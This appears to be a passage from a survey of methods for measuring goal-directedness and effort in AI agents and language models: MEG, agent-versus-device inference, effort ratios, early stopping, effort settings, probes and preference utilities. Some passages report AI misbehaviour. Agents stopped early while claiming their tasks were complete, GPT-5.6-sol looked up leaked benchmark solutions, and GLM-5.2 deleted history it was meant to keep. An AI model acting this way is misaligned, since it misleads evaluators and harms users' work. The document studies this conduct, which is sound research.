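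If the set of utility functions is flexible enough, any deterministic policy gets the highest possible score for a goal defined by its own actions, because some utility function rewards exactly those actions. MacDermott and colleagues conclude that measuring a language model's goal-directedness towards the text it writes would not be very informative. They recommend variables that exclude the actions, such as the states the actions lead to. But if the chosen variables leave out the one the agent cares about, a strongly goal-directed agent can score close to zero.

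An assessor can sometimes detect an agent's pursuit of a distant goal by measuring only the near future. If the agent can affect next week only through tomorrow's state, its MEG for tomorrow's state is at least as high as its MEG for next week's.

MEG also depends on the situations an agent encounters. Suppose two agents have the same policy except for their first move, which takes one into an open field and the other into a maze. Their scores may be very different because they make most of their decisions in different places. A high score also doesn't show that an agent would pursue the same goal elsewhere, as the CoinRun agent's behaviour showed when the coin was moved.

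Scoring an agent this way could take too much computation in large environments. MacDermott and colleagues ran their experiments on a personal laptop, but CliffWorld has only 40 squares. An assessor also needs to be able to run other policies in the environment, so a recording of the agent's behaviour isn't enough.

### Agents and devices

A system can behave non-randomly without pursuing a goal. A thermostat follows a fixed rule, and a toy car that turns whenever it meets a wall is highly predictable but may have no destination. In *Agents and Devices*, Orseau, McGill and Legg (2018) compare describing a system as a device, which responds to its inputs according to a rule, with describing it as an agent, which chooses actions that serve a goal. They start with equal odds on the two descriptions and use Bayes' rule to update the odds in favour of the one that better predicts the system's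 behaviour.

The test case is a triangle moving through a grid with walls and four coloured balloons. Under the device description, the triangle bases each move only on its last move and what is in front of it. Under the agent description, it is trying to reach one of the balloons, and takes a best action with some fixed probability and a wrong one otherwise. The method averages over many possible rules, goals and error rates. The table shows how surprising each path is under each description, in nats, and the description with the lower number fits better.

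| Path | Device | Agent |
|---|---|---|
| Runs in circles | 18.0 | 37.5 |
| Follows the walls | 20.1 | 45.6 |
| Goes straight to a balloon | 18.2 | 11.3 |
| Takes a roundabout route to a balloon | 83.5 | 72.0 |
| Moves at random | 141.6 | 144.1 |

The roundabout route took 66 steps when 36 would have been enough. The agent description was still about 100,000 times more likely, because the balloon was hard to reach and a simple rule would probably not have led there. The method can therefore recognize an agent even when it is incompetent.

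On another path, the triangle seemed to abandon one balloon for another. Assuming a single fixed goal, the path looked more like a device's than an agent's, with a surprise of 64.5 nats under the device description and 92.1 under the agent description. When Orseau and colleagues allowed occasional changes of goal, the surprise under the agent description fell to 30.3 nats.

The method has to divide all the probability between the two descriptions, even when neither fits well. Neither fits the random path well, yet the method gives the device 92%. The result also depends on which goals the researchers include. Someone could say that the wall-follower wants to avoid walls, but the only goals on the list were the four balloons.

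These probabilities do not measure optimization strength. A longer recording can make it almost certain that a system is an agent without showing that it tries any harder. The method also penalizes a slightly inefficient step as much as a disastrous one. Unlike MEG, however, it considers whether a fixed rule could explain the behaviour. If a rule such as moving towards a smell predicts a mouse's moves as well as the goal of getting cheese does, the method treats the mouse as a possible device. MEG compares the goal only with random choice, so a mouse that reliably reached the cheese would still get a high score. Both methods use only the mouse's behaviour, so neither can tell a reflex from a plan when both lead to the same moves.

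### Policies made for random goals

Xu and Rivera (2024), in *Towards Measuring Goal-Directedness in AI Systems*, avoid choosing a particular goal. They generate policies in three ways:

- choosing a policy at random
- choosing a reward function at random and computing a nearly optimal policy for it
- doing the same with a sparse reward function, which gives reward in only a few places

An agent's score is the probability that the more goal-directed of two of these methods would produce its policy, divided by the probability that the other would. These probabilities are hard to calculate, so Xu and Rivera train a classifier to predict which method a policy came from. If the two methods are equally common in the training data and the classifier assigns a probability of 0.8 to the more goal-directed one, the score is 0.8/0.2, or 4.

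The experiment used 10,000 small generated environments, each with ten states and four actions. In every state, at least one action left the agent where it was. Half of the policies were optimal for a random reward function and half were random. The most useful clue was whether a policy stayed in place. Policies with high scores stayed put less often and could reach more states. This makes sense if useful places are usually elsewhere, but relying on this clue could mislead an assessor about an agent whose goal is to guard one spot.

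Xu and Rivera then tried a similar idea on the language model Llama-2-7B. They fine-tuned copies on mathematics problems, using the prediction error on one random token, ten tokens or all the tokens in each sequence. They treated training on fewer tokens as similar to a sparser reward. A classifier using the models' internal activations correctly ordered the three kinds of model by sparsity, even when the models were trained on a different set of problems.

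The result shows that the training method leaves detectable traces, but not that the model trained on single tokens pursued a goal more strongly. The researchers had no independent measure of its goal-directedness, so the classifier may have detected a property of the training process rather than of the model's aims.

### When an agent optimizes more than its success requires

A 2024 experiment measured optimization to find out which goal a model had learned. An independent researcher trained very small transformers, the type of network used in language models, to continue a mostly predictable sequence of numbers. The models had 18,000 to 402,000 parameters. In a second phase, each model wrote every other number and the sequence's rule produced the others. The training code reinforced the model's choice if the next number fell in a target set. The researcher used three target sets of different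 sizes.

To measure optimization, the researcher compared the entropy of the next number when the model was in control with its entropy when the model's outputs were effectively random. Suppose six of eight possible numbers are in the target set, and a model succeeds 85% of the time. If it has no other preferences, success alone reduces the entropy by only 0.03 nats, because 75% of random numbers would succeed anyway. If it instead produces one particular target number 85% of the time and one particular wrong number 15% of the time, it reduces the entropy by 1.66 nats, because it is far more selective than the task requires.

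Most models optimized about as much as predicted on the task they were trained for. The researcher also scored them on the other tasks, and could distinguish them from models trained on those tasks by comparing predicted with measured optimization. Success rates alone were not enough, because a model trained on one target set sometimes succeeded at another task more often than a similar-sized model trained for that task.

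This kind of check could help with agents like the one in CoinRun, whose success at getting the coin hid its tendency to run right. But excess selectivity doesn't prove that a model has a different goal. Training with a KL penalty can make a model favour one of several equally rewarded answers, which would also make it more selective than its success requires. The method has so far worked only for tasks with a clear success or failure. Some models fell below the theoretical minimum, so the measurements or the assumptions contained errors.

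The researcher also used the models' own predictions of the sequence to estimate how much they were optimizing. These estimates were too low for the smaller target sets. The researcher suspects this is because a model that strongly steers the sequence encounters too few other outcomes to predict them well.

### Agents with a wrong map

An agent may also get a low score because it misunderstands its surroundings. *A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tested GPT-OSS-20B, an open model from OpenAI, on fully visible grids where it had to reach a goal square. The model chose the best action less often on grids that were larger or had more walls. Rotating or reflecting a grid made no significant difference, which suggests that the model was responding to the task rather than to a familiar layout.

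To find out how the model represented the grid, the researchers trained a probe to reconstruct it from the model's internal activations. The reconstructed maps were blurry, but they usually placed the agent and the goal within about two squares of their true positions. On average, 57.9% of the moves that were wrong on the real grid were correct on the reconstructed one. A score based only on the real grid would have counted these moves as failures to pursue the goal.

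That figure probably overstates how often a wrong belief caused the error. On an open grid, two of the four directions often lead towards the goal, so an inaccurate map can match a wrong move by chance. The reconstructed maps were also worse than the real grid at explaining the model's moves overall. Altering the activations at a single layer did not change the model's choices, so it is unclear whether the model uses the information the probe found.

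The study also found behaviour that a wrong map is unlikely to explain. When the grid contained a useless key, the model picked it up in 17% of its walks, and 75% of its wrong moves were towards the key. When two routes were equally short and one had a useless key on it, the model picked up the key 67.3% of the time. The researchers suspect that it had learned from its training data that keys help in games. The model always succeeded when it needed a key to open a door, so its success rate on that task did not reveal this distraction.

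### Can a score be objective?

Rajcic and Søgaard (2025) argue in *Goal-Directedness is in the Eye of the Beholder* that nobody can measure goal-directedness objectively. Goals are hard to tell apart. A mouse that runs to a piece of cheese may want that piece, any cheese, something yellow or relief from hunger. It may want to eat the cheese now or keep it for later. The mouse's behaviour so far may fit all these descriptions, even though each predicts different behaviour in some new situation.

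Rajcic and Søgaard also criticize how MEG handles cases in which nothing the agent does matters. If there is no cheese in the maze, every policy is optimal for getting cheese, including wandering at random, and MEG gives every policy a score of zero. They object that this only makes all behaviour equally goal-directed, since zero is also the highest possible score in that maze. But zero seems right if MEG measures evidence of goal-directedness, because behaviour in a maze without cheese can't show whether a mouse wants cheese.

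The objection about several agents is harder to answer. If two mice compete for the same cheese, each one's best move depends on what it expects the other to do. A mouse that walks away may be bluffing, or it may have a poor sense of smell. MEG can't represent this mutual influence because it treats everything except the agent as a fixed environment. Methods that can represent it quickly come to need more computation than is practical.

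Rajcic and Søgaard doubt that looking inside a model would solve the problem, because different systems can pursue the same goal in different ways. They trained up to 1,000 small networks on one of two tasks, and a classifier given their weights could not identify which task each had learned. This is weak evidence against Xu and Rivera's language-model experiment, which used a classifier on activations rather than weights. Xu and Rivera's models were also all fine-tuned copies of the same model, so their activations were easier to compare.

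*Agency Is Frame-Dependent* (Abel, Barreto and colleagues, 2025) defines an agent as something that has a boundary, is the source of its own actions, has a goal and adapts its behaviour to pursue it. It argues, more generally, that an observer has to make a choice before judging any of these properties. For example, an observer can count a stick as part of the person holding it or as part of the surroundings, and can count a broken thermostat that always sets the temperature to 20 degrees as having that temperature as its goal. A reward function that gives zero everywhere is consistent with any behaviour. The argument is philosophical, and the paper leaves a formal proof to future work.

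A goal-directedness score depends on the observer's choices, as both papers note, but it isn't arbitrary. Two assessors who agree on the environment, the utility function and the decisions to examine will compute the same MEG for the same policy, just as two people who agree on a frame of reference can measure the same speed. MacDermott and colleagues describe the score as the evidence that a chosen set of variables provides about goal-directedness, and warn that a lack of evidence doesn't show a lack of goals.

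Some choices of frame are better than others. *Measuring Optimization Power* proposes that describing a system as an optimizer is justified only if stating its goal and power makes the whole description of its behaviour shorter. Saying that a coin wants to land heads, for example, is no shorter than saying that it always does. Abel and colleagues mention predictive power as one possible way to choose a frame. Rajcic and Søgaard accept that the scores can be useful practical tools if researchers state their assumptions and use the scores only in suitable settings.

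The objection is strongest when the assessor doesn't know the goal and looks for one that fits. A broad enough search will find a utility function that makes almost any consistent behaviour look purposeful. An assessor can guard against this by choosing the set of possible goals before observing the agent and checking whether the best-fitting goal also predicts the agent's behaviour in situations not used in the search.

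## Separating effort from ability in language models

A task score reflects both a model's ability and how fully the model uses it. MEG doesn't separate the two, because a less able agent's actions are usually harder to predict from its goal even if it does everything it can. To measure effort, an assessor also needs an estimate of what the model could have achieved.

### Performance relative to ability

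Everitt and colleagues compare the model's actual return with two other returns. One is what it would get by choosing actions at random, and the other is what it would get by making full use of its abilities. They define goal-directedness as

(actual return − random return) ÷ (full-use return − random return)

where each return is an average over many attempts. A score of 1 means that the model makes full use of its abilities, and 0 means that it does no better than chance. The score is negative if the model does worse than chance, and a score above 1 means that the assessor has misjudged its abilities. A model can score 1 on a task that it does badly, as long as it couldn't have done better.

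In the following example, all the numbers are invented. Two models build towers, and the return is the height of the tower in centimetres.

| | Stronger model | Weaker model |
|---|---|---|
| Random return | 14 | 14 |
| Full-use return | 18 | 16 |
| Actual return | 16 | 15.8 |
| Goal-directedness | 0.5 | 0.9 |

The stronger model builds the higher tower, but it achieves only half of the improvement over chance that its abilities allow. The weaker model is capable of a smaller improvement but achieves 90% of it.

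The units of reward don't affect the ratio. In millimetres, the stronger model's score is (160 − 140)/(180 − 140), which is still 0.5. If the designer added 1,000 points to every return, the extra points would cancel in both subtractions. In the ten-fork maze, Agent C, which ignores one of the ten signs it can read, scores about 0.5, while Agent D, which follows all five signs it can read, scores 1.

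The ratio becomes unreliable when a model's abilities barely beat chance. If the full-use return were 14.2 cm, a random 0.1 cm variation in the model's average tower height would change the score by 0.5.

### Four tasks with blocks

Everitt and colleagues measured goal-directedness in a text-based world with three to five blocks, each between 5 and 10 cm high. Models can pick up, stack and measure the blocks. Each measurement has a random error with a standard deviation of 10% of the block's height, so one reading of an 8 cm block is typically off by about 0.8 cm, and the average of 16 readings by about 0.2 cm. The model is told that measurements may be noisy and that it can take any number of them.

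There are four main tasks:

- **Information Gathering:** measure the blocks and build the highest possible tower from two of them.
- **Cognitive Effort:** given the heights, divide all the blocks into two towers so that the lower one is as high as possible. The model only has to state its answer.
- **Plan and Execute:** solve the same problem and also build the towers. The program replaces 20% of the model's actions with random ones and adds a distracting excerpt from Wikipedia to 20% of its own replies.
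- **Combined Task:** do the same without knowing the heights in advance.

To estimate a model's abilities, the researchers tested it on parts of each task separately. For Information Gathering, the relevant part is estimating the height of a single block. They recorded the model's errors on this subtask and used them to simulate full effort:

1. Take the true block heights from one of the model's attempts at the full task.
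2. Add to each height an error drawn at random from the recorded ones.
3. Pick the two blocks with the highest estimates and record the true height of that tower.
4. For the random return, record the height of a tower made from two random blocks.

For example, suppose the blocks are 9.0, 8.0 and 7.6 cm high and the errors are +0.2, −0.3 and +0.4. The estimates are then 9.2, 7.7 and 8.0, so the simulation picks the first and third blocks and gets a tower of 16.6 cm instead of 17.0. A model with larger errors on the subtask makes such mistakes more often in the simulation, which lowers its full-use return. The researchers averaged 10,000 simulated rounds for each task and setting.

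The other tasks need more subtasks. Five blocks can form two towers in 15 ways, so the researchers counted how many of these arrangements a model could list. They also tested how accurately it calculated the height of a tower, whether it picked the best arrangement from a list, and how closely it could follow a building plan. If a model listed ten of the 15 arrangements, its simulated version chose from ten arrangements selected at random.

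### How the models scored

Everitt and colleagues tested eight models from Google DeepMind, OpenAI and Anthropic in March and April 2025, with 30 attempts at each task for each number of blocks. They left out reasoning models, which often made up the environment's replies.

Most of the models didn't fully use their abilities. Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash came closest. They seemed to fall slightly short on Information Gathering and the Combined Task, although the difference was within the margin of error.

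Often the models didn't measure enough. Every model took significantly fewer measurements per block when measuring was part of a larger task than when it was the whole task. In one attempt at the Combined Task, Gemini 1.5 Pro measured each block once, wrote that it should probably take more measurements, and then built suboptimal towers without taking any more.

On the Plan and Execute task, goal-directedness clearly differed from performance. No model did the task perfectly, but Claude 3.7 Sonnet and Gemini 2.0 Flash got very high goal-directedness scores because they followed plans as well in the full task as in a separate test of plan-following. GPT-4 Turbo and GPT-4o followed plans almost perfectly in the separate test but did no better than the other models on the full task, so their goal-directedness scores were lower.

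The models ranked in roughly the same order on all four tasks, which suggests that goal-directedness is partly a stable property of a model. But all the tasks used the same blocks, and the researchers write that establishing this would ideally take hundreds of tasks in tens of domains.

### Does ability on the parts carry over to the whole?

The method assumes that if a model can do each part of a task separately, it can also do the whole task. This could be false if the model doesn't see how the parts fit together. Everitt and colleagues found that the models nearly always had the right approach, but in three of the tasks, all the models needed a hint that their first arrangement might not be the best.

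A long conversation could also make a model less accurate. To test this, the researchers had the Gemini models do the parts of the task one after another in a single conversation. The models generally did better this way than on the full task, so length alone doesn't explain the shortfall. Gemini 1.5 Flash was an exception in some settings.

Mistakes can also lead to more mistakes. In *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025) gave models a list of words with a number for each. Each turn, they named one word and the model had to add its number to a running total, a task that required no planning or outside knowledge. All but the smallest models were almost perfect in the first turn. But even the best model in this test, Qwen3-32B, kept the total correct for 15 turns less than half the time. At a constant accuracy of 99% per turn, its chance of making no mistakes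 would have stayed above 50% for 68 turns.

When the researchers put wrong totals into the conversation history, the models made more errors in later turns. Larger models were affected at least as much. Qwen3 models that reasoned before answering did not have this problem.

Everitt and colleagues' simulation draws a new error for each block, so it accounts for independent errors that add up, but not for errors that make later ones more likely. Since they left out reasoning models, some of the shortfall may come from errors leading to further errors rather than from low effort. That doesn't explain the missing measurements well, though, because a model that measures a block once and moves on hasn't made an arithmetic mistake. The number of measurements is therefore better evidence of low effort than the overall score.

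A model may also hold back on the subtasks. In the published examples of height estimation, models stopped after three or five readings, although there was no limit on how many they could take. The average of five readings has a typical error of about 4.5%, and a hundred readings would reduce it to 1%. A score of 1 may therefore mean only that a model tried as hard on the long task as on the short ones.

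Everitt and colleagues also point out that they measured effort only towards the goal in the prompt. Developers may have trained the models to keep answers short and finish quickly, which conflicts with taking many measurements. A model that stops after one reading may be putting little effort into measuring the height accurately, or it may be trying to keep its answer short. This is an example of Rajcic and Søgaard's objection that different goals can explain the same behaviour.

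### Persistence

Everitt and colleagues compared their goal-directedness scores with two simpler tests of persistence. In the first, a model has to stack 15 blocks, but the tower falls when it reaches a certain height. The program reports that wind knocked it over and lets the model stop or start again. In one published example, a version of GPT-4 Turbo gave up after its tower fell at five blocks. In another, Gemini 1.5 Pro's tower fell at 11 blocks, and the model started again and stacked all 15. Ranking the models by average height gave much the same order as ranking them by goal-directedness score, except for the Gemini models.

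The second test used the height-estimation subtask, in which each extra reading improves the estimate less than the one before. The number of readings therefore measures how long a model continues as the benefit shrinks. Psychologists test people's motivation in a similar way, by asking for more and more work for the same reward. The median number of readings matched the goal-directedness ranking except for Gemini 1.5 Flash.

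A model can also persist because it is malfunctioning. Weaker models sometimes got stuck in a loop and measured the same block over and over, so the researchers used the median instead of the mean. Repeating a successful action isn't necessarily a sign of effort either. *Language Model Goal Selection Differs from Humans' in a Self-Directed Learning Task* (Molinaro, August and colleagues, 2026) compared how people and five models behaved when they could choose which goals to pursue. People gradually explored, while most of the models kept using a single solution they had found or performed surprisingly poorly.

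### When newer agents stop working

The models in Everitt and colleagues' experiments date from early 2025 or before, and developers have since released agents that can work for hours. *Long-Horizon Scaling* (Zheng, Chen and colleagues, 2026) analysed 665 runs by seven newer models on AutoLab, a set of 36 research and engineering tasks with time limits of 2 to 12 hours. The agent chose to stop early in 65.6% of the runs, typically after about a third of the available time.

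Agents tended to stop right after submitting work, but only 26% of these last submissions improved on the agent's earlier best. In 86.7% of these cases, the agent claimed in its final message that the task was complete, and in only 3.4% did it mention time.

The agents probably scored lower because they stopped early. Each run that ended early was compared with other runs in which the same model had a similar score on the same task at that moment but kept working. Those runs gained another 4.8 points out of 100 by the deadline, and 7.2 points on a second benchmark, FrontierSWE. This evidence is indirect because nobody made the stopped agents continue.

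How long agents chose to work also affected how they ranked. The table shows three of the seven models. Gains are in points per full time budget and exclude the first 5% of each run.

| Model | Median share of time used | Gain relative to available time | Gain relative to time worked |
|---|---|---|---|
| DeepSeek V4 Pro | 95% | 51.9 (1st) | 64.7 (5th) |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 21% | 41.6 (6th) | 122.8 (1st) |
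| GPT-5.5 | 21% | 32.3 (7th) | 118.6 (2nd) |

Gains usually come faster early in a run, so the last column favours agents that stop early. But Gemini 3.1 Pro and GPT-5.5 still ranked first and third when the researchers compared all the models over the same early period. GPT-5.5 made rapid progress and then stopped, so an assessor who looked only at the gain within the time limit would wrongly conclude that it was the least able of the seven.

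Zheng and colleagues recommend reporting the share of time used and the gain per unit of working time alongside the score. These numbers separate how long an agent works from how productive it is. They don't give the agent's full-use return, so they can't replace the goal-directedness ratio.

### Encouraging and discouraging prompts

Everitt and colleagues also tried to change how much effort Gemini 2.0 Flash put into Information Gathering by adding either "Really go for it" or "Nothing really matters, so why bother" to its instructions. Encouragement improved performance and discouragement reduced it, especially with five blocks. There is more to gain with five blocks, because a perfect builder would beat a random one by 2.5 cm on average, compared with 1.25 cm with three. Even with encouragement, the model fell far short of the return it was estimated to achieve if it fully used its abilities.

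Nahum, Sklar and colleagues (2026), in *Motivation in Large Language Models*, tested ten such messages on five models, including GPT-4o and Gemini 2.0 Flash, across many varied tasks. Messages that called a task meaningless or too difficult reliably reduced the quality and length of answers. Encouraging messages had mixed effects. Threatening a loss of money worked better than promising a reward in four of the five models. Another language model graded the answers for effort, so the grades partly measure apparent effort.

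The models also rated their own motivation before each task. The ratings had a correlation of 0.33 with performance, but this doesn't show that motivated models try harder, because the correlation mixes effort with ability. One of the tasks with low ratings was counting from 1 to a billion, which a model can't finish in an answer however hard it tries.

### Effort as a setting

Many developers now let users choose how much a model reasons, with settings such as low, high and extra high. *What Effort Level Should I Choose?* (Sun, Kwon and colleagues, 2026) compared these settings in eight models. Models often solved more tasks at higher settings, but not always. On Terminal-Bench, a set of 89 command-line tasks for agents, moving GPT-5.6-sol from high to extra high let it solve five new tasks, but it failed eight that it had solved at high, so its total fell from 76 to 73.

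Each result comes from a single run. In repeated runs on another benchmark, such losses were about as common as chance would predict, so extra effort may not have made any task harder for the model. But on tasks that a model solved at every effort setting, the highest setting cost up to 42 times as much as the lowest.

The effort setting also changed how the models worked. The files for SWE-Bench Pro, a programming benchmark, accidentally included the official solutions, and part of GPT-5.6-sol's extra effort at higher settings went into searching for them. It read the solution on 15.9% of tasks at the low setting and 75.0% at extra high. After the researchers removed the solutions and restricted internet access, its success rate at extra high fell from 77.3% to 59.1%.

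Extra work sometimes did harm. When GLM-5.2 had to remove secret information from a code repository, it checked its work more at its highest setting but also deleted some history it was supposed to keep. A run at a lower setting passed. Romero-Alvarado and colleagues' model allows for cases like this, because it includes failures caused by too much of a propensity.

These settings complicate the goal-directedness ratio because users can now choose part of a model's effort. If an assessor tested the subtasks at a high setting and the full task at a low one, the model would seem to be using less of its ability on the full task, when the settings had caused the difference. To measure the model's own tendency, the assessor has to use the same setting for both. Turning reasoning off doesn't remove effort. On Terminal-Bench tasks that GPT-5.6-luna solved at every setting, it averaged 21.5 model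 calls with no reasoning and 5.4 at the low setting, and the runs with no reasoning cost 4.58 times as much.

### Comparing an agent's moves with its internal map

*A Behavioural and Representational Evaluation of Goal-Directedness in Language Model Agents* tests whether GPT-OSS-20B's mistakes came from a wrong picture of the grid by comparing its moves with the best moves on the real grid and on the map reconstructed by a probe.

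The grids came in five sizes, from 7 by 7 to 15 by 15, and six wall densities, from open grids to mazes. Each combination of size and density had ten grids, and the model attempted each grid ten times. An attempt ended in failure if the model took 1.5 times as many steps as the shortest route.

The researchers first tried hiding parts of the grid, but the model did so badly that they couldn't tell whether it was unable to reach the goal or wasn't pursuing it. Even GPT-5.1 Thinking, a much stronger model, retraced its steps unnecessarily and walked towards dead ends it had already seen.

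The model's uncertainty was measured by counting how often it chose each move over repeated attempts. The probability of the move's token wasn't used because it is close to 1 once the model has finished reasoning and settled on an answer.

The probe used activations from just before the model started reasoning. Given the coordinates of a square, it predicted whether the square contained the agent, the goal, a wall or open space. It was right about 70% to 75% of the time, but less reliable for walls. A simpler, linear probe was right only 39.1% of the time on 11-by-11 grids.

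| Grids | Moves correct on the real grid | Moves correct on the reconstructed map | Wrong moves that were correct on the map |
|---|---|---|---|
| 7 by 7 | 97.3% | 90.1% | 48.3% |
| 11 by 11 | 84.1% | 77.3% | 74.2% |
| 15 by 15 | 78.7% | 78.5% | 60.1% |
| Open, all sizes | 100% | 94.6% | no wrong moves |
| Mazes, all sizes | 66.6% | 65.8% | 37.4% |

Either a lack of ability or less effort would explain the lower accuracy on harder grids. Wrong beliefs, the third possible explanation, fit the maze results least well, because most wrong moves in the mazes were also wrong on the model's own map.

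The reverse comparison weakens this explanation. Of the moves that were wrong on the reconstructed map, between 61.1% and 86.6% were correct on the real grid, depending on its size. The model must therefore have used information that the map didn't capture. A looser test counted a move as correct if it was best for any of several likely positions of the agent and the goal. This accounted for more of the moves than the real grid did, partly because allowing more positions automatically makes more directions count as correct.

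Probes can also reveal changes that behaviour doesn't show. The map reconstructed by one probe was about 75% accurate before the model reasoned and 60% accurate afterwards. Another probe, trained to predict the model's moves, got the next move right 41.5% of the time before reasoning and 66.5% afterwards. But sequences of five or more moves were easier to predict from the activations before reasoning, though the probe still got all five right only 7.3% of the time. An assessor who probes only just before the model acts may therefore miss a long-term plan.

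The researchers ran the model at its low reasoning setting because, at a higher setting, it often didn't finish reasoning on large grids with many walls, even with 10,000 tokens. More reasoning might have prevented some of its wrong moves. The researchers also didn't test its navigation ability separately, so their results can't be converted into a goal-directedness ratio.

Altering a single layer had no effect on the model's choices, but replacing the activations in every layer at once with those from a grid where the agent or the goal was somewhere else always changed its move. The information therefore affects the model's choices, but it seems to be spread across many layers. The experiment doesn't show that the model relies on the particular map that the probe reconstructed.

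## Whether models work harder for what they say they value

An assessor could skip many of the experiments in the previous section if a language model could reliably report how hard it tries. Models give consistent answers when asked what they prefer, how motivated they are or how they usually behave, and these answers predict some of their later choices. There is much less evidence that the answers predict effort.

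### From choices to utilities

In *Utility Engineering*, Mazeika, Yin and colleagues (2025) asked 23 language models to choose between pairs of outcomes, such as "You receive a pet parrot" and "AIs gain the legal right to own property". The model had to answer A or B. The researchers also swapped the order of the options, in case a model favoured whichever came first.

To turn the answers into utilities, they used a Thurstonian model, which treats the utility of each outcome as a random draw from a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ². It assumes that the language model draws one utility for each outcome and chooses the outcome with the higher draw. The probability of choosing x over y is then

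Φ((μ(x) − μ(y)) / √(σ²(x) + σ²(y)))

where Φ(z) is the probability that a standard normal variable is below z. A program adjusts the means and variances until these probabilities match the observed choices as closely as possible. If the square root equals 1, the formula gives the following results.

| Gap between the mean utilities | Probability of choosing the higher one |
|---|---|
| 0 | 50% |
| 0.5 | 69% |
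| 1 | 84% |
| 2 | 97.7% |
| 3 | 99.9% |

Doubling every mean and standard deviation would not change any of these probabilities, and neither would adding 100 to every mean, so the units and the zero point are conventions. The forum post *do llms have stable preferences*, which rates tasks with a similar formula, sets the rating of opting out to zero, so a positive rating means the model tends to choose the task over opting out.

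The gap between two utilities reflects how consistently the model chooses one outcome over the other. Suppose a person picks $2 over $1 in 99% of trials, and $1 million over $1 just as often. If the variances are equal, the two fitted gaps are the same, although most people would work much harder for the million. If the person never picks the $1, these choices put no upper limit on either gap, and their sizes then depend on other comparisons or on the settings of the fitting program.

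Mazeika and colleagues use the quality of the fit to measure how coherent a model's preferences are. In the largest models, less than 1% of sampled triples formed a cycle, in which a model prefers x to y, y to z and z to x. This is good evidence of a stable ranking, but it doesn't show that the model would act to bring about the outcomes it ranks highest.

### A writing competition with different prizes

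Zhou and Ackerman (2026), in *When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives*, tested whether models write better when success would lead to an outcome they value. They fitted utilities to the choices of seven models, including DeepSeek V3.2, GPT-5.4 mini and Kimi K2.5. Each outcome was either a political policy or saving the lives of animals, people of a certain religion or people from a certain country. The utilities predicted 94.4% of the choices left out of the fitting. Among the animal outcomes, which included saving humans, all seven models ranked saving 60 humans highest and saving one cockroach among the three lowest.

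Some of the rankings were disturbing. According to *Do LLMs Have Desires?*, a forum post about the experiment, the models valued people from sub-Saharan African countries much more than people from Western Europe. It matters a lot whether such preferences affect what a model does outside a questionnaire.

The test had three steps:

1. The researchers picked one outcome from the top third of a model's ranking and one from the bottom third.
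2. The model wrote two entries for a competition on the same topic. One prompt promised that a sponsor would fund the highly valued outcome if the entry won, and the other promised the less valued outcome.
3. Three other language models compared the entries without seeing the promised outcomes, and either picked the better one or declared a tie.

The entries were essays, grant proposal abstracts, technical incident reports or Chinese-to-English translations. The judges compared 8,400 pairs, 75 for each combination of model, task and type of outcome. They found a clear winner in only 3,865, and the win rates below exclude ties.

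Zhou and Ackerman also varied other parts of the prompt, to check that the judges could detect a difference in quality. A win rate of 50% means the change had no effect.

| Prompt | Compared with | Win rate | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| Highly valued outcome | Less valued outcome | 51.2% | 48.7–53.6% |
| Highly valued outcome | Funding for a children's hospital | 48.6% | 45.7–51.4% |
| Instruction to try hard | No such instruction | 76.8% | 71.8–81.8% |
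| "You are a world-class" writer or translator | "You are a skilled" one | 61.2% | 57.1–65.7% |
| Harmful outcome | No outcome | 40.5% | 35.7–45.3% |

The prospect of a highly valued outcome made no reliable difference to the models' work in any of the 28 combinations of model and task. Telling the models to try hard improved their work in 25 of the combinations, so they were capable of better work than they normally produced.

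Length may explain part of the instruction's effect. The instruction made essays 17 words longer on average and incident reports 66 words longer, and the judges tended to prefer longer texts. But it also led to deeper arguments in essays and more fluent translations. With highly valued outcomes, the only hint of a change was that grant abstracts were about five words longer, and this difference was not significant after the researchers corrected for the number of features they tested.

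### Other explanations for the result

The utilities may have been too close together to matter. If so, pairs with larger gaps should show a larger effect, but Zhou and Ackerman found no significant trend. The tenth of pairs with the largest gaps had the highest win rate, 57.3%, though the rates in the other tenths rose and fell without a pattern. The researchers accept that an effect might appear at even higher utilities.

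This test also depends on the units of the fit. Zhou and Ackerman ran a separate fit for each model and type of outcome, so a gap of 2 between two religion outcomes may not mean the same as a gap of 2 between two policy outcomes. The main comparison is more reliable because it depends only on the order of the outcomes.

The models wrote the entries without a separate reasoning stage, so they may not have considered what the prize meant. When the researchers turned reasoning on for the essays, the highly valued outcomes still had no effect. The researchers also found no reliable effect on tasks with objectively correct answers. Models solved 57.7% of the programming problems in LiveCodeBench with a highly valued outcome at stake, 59.5% with a less valued one and 57.3% with none.

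The results for harmful outcomes show that the promised consequences have some effect on the models' work. Zhou and Ackerman chose causes that developers had probably trained the models to avoid helping. Even after outright refusals were removed, the entries written for these causes were worse than those written for no particular cause. This could be a milder form of refusal learned in training, rather than a sign that the models generally work harder for outcomes they rank higher.

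The models may also have doubted that a sponsor would save 1,000 lives because of an essay, so a more believable stake might have more influence. Because of the cost, the researchers did not test the most advanced models available.

### Motivation ratings and the choice of a task

These results seem to contradict Nahum and colleagues, who concluded that language models behave as if they have motivation. The models' motivation ratings for 1,305 small tasks, on a scale from 0 to 100, were stable, with an average correlation of 0.88 between two ratings of the same task. The ratings' correlation with performance was 0.33 when they were made before a task and 0.41 when they were made afterwards.

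The ratings also predicted which tasks the models would choose. In a separate conversation, the researchers told each model to pick one of two tasks and do it, but stopped it once it had chosen. When a model made the same choice twice, the task it chose was rated about 12 points higher on average. A difference in rating predicted the choice much more strongly for GPT-4o than for Llama 3.1 8B. By the researchers' fitted formula, GPT-4o would choose a task rated 10 points higher about 75% of the time, while Llama 3.1 8B would choose it only 55% of the time.

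### Comparing tasks and comparing stakes

The two studies are compatible because they compare different things. Nahum and colleagues used correlations to compare a model's work across tasks, whereas Zhou and Ackerman kept the task the same and changed only what depended on it. In this invented example, a judge scores a model's work from 1 to 7.

| Task | Motivation rating | Score with a valued outcome at stake | Score with an unwanted outcome at stake |
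|---|---|---|---|
| Write a short poem | 90 | 6 | 6 |
| Summarize an article | 70 | 5 | 5 |
| Count to a billion | 5 | 1 | 1 |

The motivation ratings predict the scores almost perfectly, but the stake has no effect on any task.

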